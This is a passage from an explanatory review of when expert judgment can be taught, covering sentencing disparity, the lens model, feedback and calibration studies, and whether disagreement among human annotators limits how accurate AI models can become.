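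For this reason, TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* distinguishes differences between judges from unwarranted disparity. Alschuler's *Disparity* (2005) argues that the federal guidelines failed in both principle and practice, often treating similar offenders differently and probably increasing disparity. Rules can also be unjust when applied consistently. The federal rules punished crack cocaine differently from the same amount of powder cocaine. If every judge applied that distinction identically, there would be no disparity between them, but people could still think the distinction was wrong.

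*Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* replies to the claim, named after the Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun, that more uniform sentences must be less fair. It argues that rules remove one kind of error but introduce another. Suppose a rule puts two burglars in the same category and gives both 24 months, but the full facts of their cases would justify 20 months for one and 28 for the other. The rule is wrong by 4 months each time, so its average squared error is 16. Now suppose that judges with discretion give each burglar the right sentence on average, but their individual sentences have a standard deviation of 6 months. Their average squared error is 36, so the rule is fairer. If the standard deviation were 3 months, their average squared error would be 9, and discretion would be fairer.

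The article finds that under plausible conditions the reduction in scatter often outweighs the harm from ignoring relevant differences. The spread in the Second Circuit experiment makes this easy to believe. But the calculation assumes that there is a right sentence for each burglar and that judges' sentences are scattered around it. If one judge wants to deter other burglars and another wants to rehabilitate this one, they may be aiming at different sentences.

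### What reoffending can and cannot tell a judge

The closest thing to an outcome label for a sentence is whether the offender commits another crime. When cases are randomly assigned, judges in the same courthouse see similar offenders, so researchers can compare how many people are arrested again after release when their judges give longer or shorter sentences. If an extra year in prison doesn't reform people, such comparisons could correct a judge who believes it does. Such beliefs seem to influence sentences. In Clancy and colleagues' survey, judges who thought the system succeeded in rehabilitating offenders gave longer prison terms.

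Arrest records are an imperfect measure because police don't catch everyone and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. It is also impossible to observe what a particular prisoner would have done if free. Better records would help with these problems, but they would not show how much punishment a robbery deserves, or whether one offender's long sentence deterred other people from robbery. When the judges in the survey named their main goal, 33% of their answers were deterring other people and 11% were retribution. A judge with either goal could not tell whether a sentence had achieved its purpose by learning whether the offender was arrested again.

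## What makes a judgment teachable?

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often chose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they describe their surprise at agreeing about when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation has to contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues.

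Nurses who care for newborn babies can see early signs of serious infection and later get a blood test result that settles the question. Some nurses could spot these infections before the test did, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular babies and found a range of signs. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a course for new nurses.

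A share trader may have as much practice and feedback as a nurse and still have little skill at predicting prices, because the cues they would need to learn don't exist. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

Experts often can't tell from how sure they feel which of these positions they are in. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training, and after each interview he felt he knew how the candidate would do. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of information fit together, so several weak pieces that repeat each other can make a person very sure. A pupil therefore can't identify the better teacher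 by how certain each one sounds. Developers could make the same mistake if they give extra weight to the most confident raters.

It is harder than it looks to tell whether a task has reliable cues, because people fail both at tasks that lack them and at tasks nobody has yet learned to do, such as chick sexing before the 1920s. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible, partly because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers, but those experts may have failed because nobody had yet learned how to do it.

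### Professions with strong and weak expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers with a low opinion of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Researchers with a high opinion of experts had mostly studied fields such as physics. He argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied, and that the task made the difference. Kahneman and Klein give his lists:

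| Evidence of expertise | Professions |
|---|---|
| Strong | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Weak | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Mixed | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

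Most professions in the weak group involve predicting what people will do, and practitioners often wait a long time to find out whether they were right. Most in the strong group involve judging things that stay the same while the expert looks at them.

Kahneman and Klein suspect that most professionals are skilled at only some of what they do. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company can be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein see this uneven skill as one source of overconfidence, because good feedback on one task can make people sure of themselves on another.

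A small change in the question can also determine whether a judgment is teachable. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company's shares should be worth, because a fairly simple rule based on its earnings gives a good answer. The same analyst, with the same data, can hardly learn to predict whether the price will go up. So it makes little sense to ask whether "financial judgment" or "medical judgment" is teachable without naming the decision.

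### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Prompt feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting "kind" if it gives people clear and accurate feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback leads them to wrong conclusions. He illustrates a wicked setting with an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions usually came true.

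Most wicked settings are less dramatic. Suppose a manager hires only graduates of famous universities, sees 80% of them do well, and concludes that the policy works. Perhaps 80% of the rejected applicants would have done well too, but the manager will never find out. Larrick and Feiler note that doctors also see a biased sample of results, because only some patients come back. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, add that some patients go to another doctor and some diagnoses stay uncertain.

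A person can still learn a judgment in a setting like this if someone else has checked it. Medical students don't have to try treatments on patients to learn which ones work, because researchers have already compared thousands of patients who had a treatment with others who didn't. Without such comparisons, a profession can successfully teach its students a mistake, as in Larrick and Feiler's example of bloodletting, which doctors accepted for centuries.

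### The lens model

To find out why a judgment goes wrong, researchers need to separate what the task allows from what the judge does. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way of doing this, the lens model, to study how people see. Kenneth Hammond later applied it to the judgments of clinicians. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, explain its parts, which work like this:

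1. The judge wants to know something that nobody can observe directly, such as how well an applicant will do at university. This is the outcome.
2. The judge can see some cues, such as school grades and an interview. Each cue goes with the outcome to some degree, and none is perfect.
3. The judge combines the cues into a judgment, giving some more weight than others, and not always the same weight each time.
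4. Later, the researcher compares the judgments with the outcomes over many cases.

The cues are like a lens through which the judge looks at the outcome. In Hammond's 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an intelligence test was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line and 0 that they were unrelated.

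The lens model equation breaks such a correlation into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the task. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best prediction that a weighted sum of the cues can give.
- R_s is the judge's consistency. It is the correlation between the actual judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best describes them.
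- G, called matching, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the task does.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above 0 if the judge picks up something useful that the sums miss, such as a cue that the researcher didn't list or a meaningful combination of cues.

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts students' university marks from their school grades and an interview. Grades and interviews are unrelated to each other. Grades correlate 0.8 with university marks, and interviews don't predict them at all, so R_e is 0.8. The tutor gives the interview a third more weight than the grades, which makes G 0.6. The tutor is also fairly consistent, with an R_s of 0.9, and notices nothing else of use, so C is 0. Then

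r_a = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

Learning to ignore the interview would help the tutor more than becoming perfectly consistent. It would raise achievement to 0.72, while perfect consistency with the same weights would raise it only to 0.48. Both improvements together would raise it to 0.80, the most that teaching could achieve without new cues.

If the tutor also noticed something useful in applicants' letters that the researcher hadn't recorded, C might be 0.2. That would add about 0.05 (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.44) to the original 0.43.

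### What the lens studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 such tasks in 78 papers, covering about 50 years of research. These are the average values:

| | All tasks | Tasks with novices | Tasks with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
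| Consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unlisted knowledge (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Experts look worse than novices here, but the two groups mostly judged different things. Novices often did laboratory exercises with two or three cues, while every field study had more than three. After adjusting for the predictability of the task and for C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their rules more consistently than novices, but their rules matched the task no better and their judgments were no more accurate. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that long experience can make people apply a rule more consistently without improving the rule.

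C is the closest these studies come to measuring tacit knowledge. It was much higher for experts, as we would expect if they notice things that researchers don't think to list. But at the experts' average values, it adds only about 0.06 to their achievement. A simple weighted sum of the listed cues could capture most of what they got right, which is why statistical models of a judge often do well.

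People also matched noisy tasks about as well as predictable ones. Across all the tasks, R_e had almost no correlation with either G or R_s. This qualifies the claim that skill needs a regular environment. In a noisy task, even the best possible judge will often be wrong, but people may still be able to learn how to weigh the cues. A judgment can therefore be teachable though its results are disappointing. (In field studies, people did become more consistent as tasks became more predictable, and few of the tasks anywhere were close to pure chance.)

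The accuracy of people's judgments varies widely between real tasks. In the collection by Kaufmann and colleagues, which left out studies that gave people feedback during the task, executives' predictions of *Time* magazine's advertising sales had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual sales. Teachers' predictions of young children's reading scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual scores. The correlation was −0.01 for psychologists and case managers predicting which prisoners would be violent. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had no correlation with how long the patients lived.

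A zero like this could occur even if the pathologists were good at reading slides. The slides may have held little information about survival, in which case R_e is low and better teaching wouldn't have helped. Or the information may have been there and the pathologists weighed it wrongly, in which case G is low and teaching might have helped a great deal. The same pathologists might also have been excellent at diagnosing Hodgkin's disease.

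### Telling people the answer, or telling them about the task

Someone who wants to improve the admissions tutor's predictions could give three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback would be each student's eventual marks. Cognitive feedback would describe the tutor's habits, such as giving the interview more weight than the grades. Task information would describe how the cues relate to marks, for example that interviews don't predict them.

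Outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with two cues. In noisy tasks with more cues, several experiments found that it taught little, and one found that it interfered with learning. This is partly because small samples often produce misleading correlations. If the tutor follows 25 students, a useless interview score will correlate with their marks by chance, by more than 0.2 in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. To notice even that, the tutor would have to remember all 25 students and their marks. A colleague who has studied the records can tell the tutor in one sentence whether the score is useful.

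William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed this research in 1989. Karelaia and Hogarth cite that review as finding that people learn more from task information than from cognitive feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth's own analysis compares people's achievement in the first and last blocks of training. The training lasted about 100 trials on average. Some experiments gave more than one kind of feedback, so they count in more than one row.

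| Feedback | Number of tasks | Achievement at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Own habits (cognitive) | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

People who had no feedback gained more than people who learned the outcomes, but only ten tasks were done without feedback, and people who start lower have more room to improve. Once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for starting level and for differences between the tasks, neither outcomes nor cognitive feedback made a detectable difference. Task information improved G × R_s, the part of performance that depends on the judge, by about 0.1, but had no significant effect on achievement itself.

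The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reports that information about the task is the most effective feedback. That fits the earlier research, but the 2007 figures support it less strongly than one might expect.

The weakness of outcome feedback may matter less for AI models than for people. With 10,000 students instead of 25, chance correlations would typically be around 0.01, and a model doesn't have to hold the cases in memory. But more cases only reduce noise. If the records contain only applicants whom the tutor admitted, or if a doctor has spread the disease he was predicting, a model will learn the same wrong lesson more firmly from more records of the same kind.

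Learners also need a source of task information, and Larrick and Feiler warn that great skill can make someone worse at teaching beginners, because experts tend to leave out steps that have become automatic.

Guidance that helps beginners can make experts perform worse. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of everything visible in them, or from the list followed by the photograph. The lists were accurate but included irrelevant features. Trainees made better diagnoses when they read the list before seeing the photograph, presumably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way.

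### Learning how sure to be

Probability calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual results, is a good test of these ideas because researchers can measure it the same way in weather, medicine and politics. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. American weather forecasters do much better. When the meteorologists in a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time.

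Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 34 days out of 100. One forecaster says "34%" every day. Another says "90%" on 30 days, 27 of them wet, and "10%" on the other 70, 7 of them wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps you decide whether to take an umbrella. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how Tetlock scored experts on both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

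The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 34% scores about 0.22, and the other scores 0.09.

Weather forecasters have nearly ideal conditions for learning. They have good cues, make forecasts every day, often as percentages, and know within a day or so whether it rained. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found that forecasts of temperature and rain were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed. Differences between the tasks were much greater than differences between the forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. The forecasters' skill still mattered, but people who have all had good training and the same computer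 guidance differ little.

Doctors judging pneumonia did far worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. Nine doctors examined about 1,500 patients with coughs and estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia before seeing an X-ray. Of the patients they gave about a 90% chance, at most about one in five had it.

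The doctors may have given such high estimates because they forgot how rare pneumonia is among people who cough. Caution is a less likely explanation, since a cautious doctor can treat a patient whose chance is 15% without calling it 90%. Suppose 3% of patients with a cough have pneumonia, and a crackle in the chest occurs in 80% of those patients and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, 24 with pneumonia and 97 without it will have the crackle. The chance of pneumonia in a patient with the crackle is therefore 24 / 121, or about 20%, even though the crackle is typical of the disease. Doctors who rarely write down a probability, and who often don't hear what happened to the patient, have little chance to learn this from experience.

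Training can improve calibration quickly. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and say how sure they were of each answer. After each session, the participants studied detailed feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, with nearly all the gain coming after the first round of feedback. In a second experiment, three sessions had much the same effect.

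This feedback probably worked so fast because it summed up many answers at once. Being wrong once when you said you were 90% sure may just be bad luck, but luck is a very unlikely explanation if you say it 50 times and are right 35 times instead of 45. But what people learned carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Some of them may have learned only to say "75%" instead of "90%" on the kind of question they had practiced.

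Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast world events in tournaments run by the US intelligence community. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned these forecasters to receive training or not. The training in probability taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. It improved both calibration and discrimination.

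*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) followed the training over four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour, and each year the people who had it got Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. That would turn a score of 0.20 into about 0.18. The gain is small, but it comes from randomised comparisons that scored answers to new questions against real outcomes, which few other studies of professional training can offer. The participants had volunteered for a forecasting contest, so people who have to attend a course might gain less.

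The lesson may have transferred to new questions better than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's because it taught people a way to approach any question. Asking how often similar events have happened would help with forecasting an election or a ceasefire, or diagnosing a cough. The tournament also suggests that Kahneman and Klein's conclusion is too pessimistic if applied to all political forecasting. But most of its questions concerned the coming months, so its results don't conflict with what they wrote about the distant future.

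### Five judgments compared

Teaching judgment in the professions discussed earlier also requires that practitioners agree on what they are trying to achieve. Kahneman and Klein could mostly take this agreement for granted, since nobody disputes that a fire commander should put out the fire. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment would need different lessons even if they knew exactly what every sentence achieves.

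Organisations can sometimes supply a missing condition for teaching a judgment. A hospital can tell its pathologists what later happened to their patients. An exam board's checks give examiners prompt feedback, although only on how closely they follow the senior examiners' standard. A parliament could tell judges which purpose of punishment to put first, but that would settle the disagreement over purposes by authority.

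The ratings in this table are approximate, and each applies to the judgment as people usually make it.

| Judgment | Regular cues | Prompt feedback | Agreed goal | Cues that a teacher can point out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Yes | Yes, during or soon after the game | Yes | Mostly: weaker players can follow a master's idea once someone leads them through it |
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | Yes for temperature and rain, less for hail | Yes, within a day | Yes | Yes, many are measurements |
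| Reading a biopsy | Strong for clear cancers, weaker for borderline cases | Seldom | Mostly, but not on where to draw the line between classes | Often, on the slide itself |
| Marking an essay | Partly, through the mark scheme | Yes, but only from senior examiners | Partly | Quotations and errors yes, originality much less |
| Sentencing an offender | Weak for reoffending | Rarely, and after years | No | The facts of the case yes, how much each should count no |

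## Does disagreement between experts limit how good a model can become?

Pathologists, examiners and judges still disagree with one another after training, and many AI researchers treat the rate at which people agree as the highest score a model can reach. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this idea in research on language processing, where models learn from answers supplied by annotators (people who label data). They found six papers that stated the idea, some by leading researchers. None cited a source for it, and a professional search service couldn't find one either.

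The six papers don't all claim the same thing. One calls agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier", whereas Resnik and Lin wrote only that it limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Whether either claim holds depends on whether we want a model to agree with one particular expert, to agree with the average expert (the majority vote or mean rating of many), or to be right. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

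### Two ways to agree on 80% of questions

Suppose some radiologists judge whether films show a tumour. Every film has a right answer, and each radiologist gets 11.3% of the films wrong through slips that have nothing to do with anyone else's. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80

A model that is always right will agree with any one radiologist on 88.7% of films, so when scored against a single radiologist it will appear to get about one film in nine wrong. The majority vote of three radiologists is right on about 96.5% of films, and that of five on about 98.8%, so the same model's score rises as more radiologists vote.

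A model could also learn to read films correctly from these radiologists, even though each of them is sometimes wrong. For any kind of film, about 89% of the labels are correct and the mistakes are scattered, so with enough films the correct label is clearly the most common.

Now suppose some examiners pass or fail essays and never slip. Half of them reward bold arguments and half reward careful ones, and the two standards give different verdicts on 40% of the essays. Examiners who share a standard always agree, and examiners with different standards agree on 60% of essays, so a random pair agrees on

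0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

Half the examiners will reject any verdict a model gives on a disputed essay, so it can match a random examiner on at most 80% of essays, even with a million more marked essays to learn from. But if someone tells the model which examiner's standard to apply, it can match that examiner on every essay. The limit exists because the model has to give a single verdict on essays where the examiners are split between two. It is also unclear what the right verdict on those essays would be until the exam board chooses a standard.

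These two examples are the extremes of what 80% agreement can mean. If a share p of a large group of experts answers yes to a question, two random experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The more popular answer matches a random expert with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. For example, when 90% say yes, two experts agree 82% of the time, but the answer "yes" matches an expert 90% of the time. The popular answer matches a random expert more often than a second expert would, unless the experts are unanimous or evenly split, when the two do equally well. So if experts agree with each other 80% of the time, the best single set of answers will match a random expert between 80% and 88.7% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest this best score could be, rather than a limit on how high it can go.

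It matters which example a real dataset resembles, but it may not be possible to tell from the labels. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous two-way choices can distinguish raters who firmly hold two different standards from raters who guess at random. Such an analysis also can't rule out that the raters had no preference and chose only because they had to.

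Asking the same people again helps separate random slips from lasting disagreement. If the radiologists' slips are independent each time, they will contradict themselves on 20% of films, as often as they contradict each other, while the examiners will never contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often raters contradict each other and how often they contradict themselves measures the lasting part of their disagreement. By this measure, about a quarter of the disagreement between pathologists in Elmore's skin biopsy study was lasting. Letting raters answer "no preference" reveals the remaining possibility, that they don't favor either option.

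### When experts give ratings

For marks and other ratings, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect of random error in 1904. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* gives his formula, which estimates how strongly two things would correlate if we could measure both without error:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

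The reliability of a single expert's ratings, ρ, is the same as the ICC. A model that always gives the same case the same score has a reliability of 1, and no true correlation can exceed 1, so the model's correlation with a single expert's ratings cannot exceed √ρ. Two experts' ratings correlate with each other at only ρ, which is lower because both contain random error.

Averaging several ratings removes some of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of n ratings:

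nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.269, a figure from a study of psychiatrists' ratings.

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 0.802 | 0.90 |

A model that correlated 0.45 with single ratings would be close to the maximum of 0.52 and far above the 0.27 that another psychiatrist would typically reach, even though 0.45 would look mediocre by itself.

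Researchers sometimes use these limits to find out whether a low score comes from the model or from disagreement among its raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in pictures, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The highest possible correlation with the averaged ratings was about 0.74, and the model reached 0.26. The raters disagreed severely, but the model still had plenty of room to improve.

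But estimates of such limits can be far off. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated tasks with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80, and Spearman's correction gave estimates from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses different formulas to estimate how well any model could predict people's emotion labels. If a model scores clearly above the limit, the researchers take this as a warning that they may have set the limit too low or that the test answers may have leaked to the model. They don't conclude that the model is superhuman, because no amount of skill would let it predict people's random errors.

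The formulas also treat all disagreement as random error. If about half of a large group of examiners give an essay 18 and the rest give it 10, the average will be close to 14, and adding more examiners will make it more stable. A model could learn to predict that average almost perfectly, although no examiner would have given the essay a 14.

### Models that agree with people better than people do

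Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Some identified medical terms in doctors' notes or heart attacks in patient records. For these 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84. Boguslav and Cohen were looking for such cases, so we can't use the 20 to estimate how common they are. The median score across all the systems in their collection was 0.64.

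Some of the 20 may also have benefited from an uneven comparison. Researchers usually measured the systems with F1, which penalises missed items and false alarms but does not correct for chance agreement. They often measured the annotators with kappa, which does correct for it. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two measures are equivalent when chance agreement is near zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text. Chance agreement is higher when people sort cases into two groups, so the two measures can differ.

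Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measures for both. They simulated two annotators who answered yes or no according to a single cue, x, with some randomness:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. Both annotators then labelled the same 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

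The model agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other because it had no randomness of its own. When x is 1, each annotator says yes 73% of the time. Two annotators then agree 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61% of the time, but a model that always outputs yes agrees with each of them 73% of the time. The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling the cases twice. A model can therefore agree with a person more often than that person agrees with their own earlier answers.

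In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues made one annotator more likely than the other to say yes. This widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise between them. But part of that lead comes from how agreement is calculated, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any answer matches one of them. If two annotators agree on 80% of cases, a model that copied one of them would agree with that one on 100% of cases and with the other on 80%, an average of 90%. Beating the agreement between two annotators is therefore weak evidence that a model judges well.

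The model's advantage can disappear if it lacks information that the annotators use. Two doctors who have both examined a patient, for instance, may agree for reasons that a model reading only their notes can't learn. The researchers tested this by giving the annotators a second cue and hiding it from the model. Among the 27 settings in which the model always gave its best guess, it fell behind in only one. In that setting, the annotators relied heavily on the hidden cue, applied the same standard and were very consistent. The researchers chose the settings themselves, so this count doesn't measure how often real models fall behind.

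Models also used to be much worse, which may be why the belief in a ceiling lasted. Both studies found that models do better where annotators agree more, so it was easy to think that disagreement was limiting them. Richie and colleagues describe researchers who paid people to label a new test of word similarity because they thought models had reached the ceiling on older ones.

A clearer recent example comes from *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), in which four people scored 168 images. Pairs of them agreed at an average weighted kappa of 0.53. An AI judge agreed with each person at 0.53 to 0.58 and with their majority at 0.73. For a fairer comparison, each person's scores correlated with the average of the other three at 0.59 to 0.66, while the model's scores correlated with the average of all four at 0.70. An average of four is slightly more reliable than an average of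 three, but by the Spearman–Brown formula this explains only about 0.02 of the difference.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, made a broader comparison with 18 models and 20 datasets. A model passed if replacing one person's answers with its own did not lower agreement within the panel by more than a small margin. When asked to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and agreement rose in 49 of those 71. On one dataset, which had known answers, the test identified the accurate models well. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

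High agreement between people did not guarantee that a model could match them. On a dataset called *Loneliness*, people's agreement was 0.90, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Every model lowered the panel's agreement, and the best one brought it down to 0.61. Omar and colleagues also simulated raters with two different standards. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, but when that group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely did, so a model could fail even if it applied the smaller group's standard perfectly.

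### Mistakes that experts share

Random slips cancel out when many experts vote, but shared mistakes do not, and we cannot detect them from how often experts agree. Suppose the radiologists in the earlier example were all taught to mistake a certain harmless shadow for a tumour, and the shadow appears on 10% of films. Each also departs at random from that training on 11.3% of films. Any two of them still agree on 80% of films, and a model that has learned their shared training still agrees with each of them on 88.7%. These agreement rates are the same as before, but the model is now right on only 90% of films. It is still more accurate than the radiologists, who are right on 81%, but it has learned the mistake they were taught. Adding radiologists with the same training would only make the mistake look better supported.

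A model can also turn a common mistake among experts into one it always makes. If 60% of radiologists misread a certain kind of film, a model that learns the majority's answer will misread every film of that kind.

A very high score can therefore be a bad sign. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. The researchers estimate that 97.1% of its labels are correct, so a model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing the labellers' errors. Their best model scored 86%, so this was not yet a concern. The estimate came from one listener who checked 197 clips, and three of the listener's answers were wrong.

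Adding AI judges doesn't solve the problem, because they may share mistakes with people and with one another. *JABER* (2026) notes that the length and order of answers can consistently sway AI judges. It proposes a quality-control method that treats agreement between judges as a sign either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias. Picking models from different developers may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that, with one way of reading the models' verdicts, two models agreed on a wrong answer 9.8% of the time within a family and 8.9% across families. With another, the rate was slightly higher across families.

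That paper also tests a check that needs no labels. If a model accepts both a claim and its opposite, it must be wrong about one of them. But if two models both accept a false claim and reject its true opposite, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

### Can people certify a model that judges better than they do?

If experts are the only source of answers, it is hard to see how they could confirm that a model has surpassed them. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) propose a method for doing so, though it has two limits.

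1. The average expert's accuracy is at most the square root of the experts' average agreement. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time, for example, should both be right on at least 81% of questions, and they agree on all of those. So if they agree on only 80%, their accuracy can't be above √0.80, or 89.4%. This assumes that an expert is at least as likely as usual to be right when another expert is right.
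2. The model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the experts' majority vote. This assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

The first limit is the highest accuracy the average expert could have. If the model agrees with the majority at a higher rate than that, it is more accurate than the average expert.

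Xu and colleagues applied their method to a test in which people and models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators labelled each of 10,000 pairs, and from their agreement the researchers calculated that the average annotator's accuracy was at most about 88%. A model from 2020 agreed with the majority on 91.9% of pairs, and they were over 99.9% confident that it was better than the average annotator. On a smaller test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the best model also came out ahead, but with only 47% to 62% confidence, depending on the method. When the reviews had five possible labels instead of two, no model came out ahead.

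The confidence figures account for chance in the choice of test questions, but not for false assumptions. Shared mistakes can make the second assumption false. Suppose every radiologist reads 90 films out of 100 correctly, and on each of the other 10, 60% make the same mistake and the rest are right. The average radiologist is right on 94% of films, and two radiologists agree on 95.2%, so the first limit is √0.952, or 97.6%. A model that has learned the majority's answers agrees with the majority of a large panel on all 100 films. The method would certify the model as better than the average radiologist, though it is right on only 90 films.

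Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions by asking ten people which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 images, where the right answer was known. Both assumptions held. When the majority was wrong about a shape, the stronger of their two models was right 89.5% of the time. But they had trained these models on computer-generated images, apparently with labels from the program that made them, so the models could not learn the annotators' mistakes, whereas a model trained on experts' judgments can learn the experts' mistakes.

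The method also assumes that every question has one right answer, so it doesn't apply to the examiners with two standards. Where right answers exist, Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some of them to check the method's assumptions.

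## Can a model learn a judgment that experts cannot teach each other?

A model can outscore the average radiologist by making fewer slips, even if radiologists could have taught it everything it knows. A model would have to learn from feedback a judgment that experts cannot teach people to refute the benchmark argument's first claim. The best candidates are models that avoid repeating their teachers' random errors, learn from a long record of professional decisions, or learn from later outcomes.

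### A psychologist without bad days

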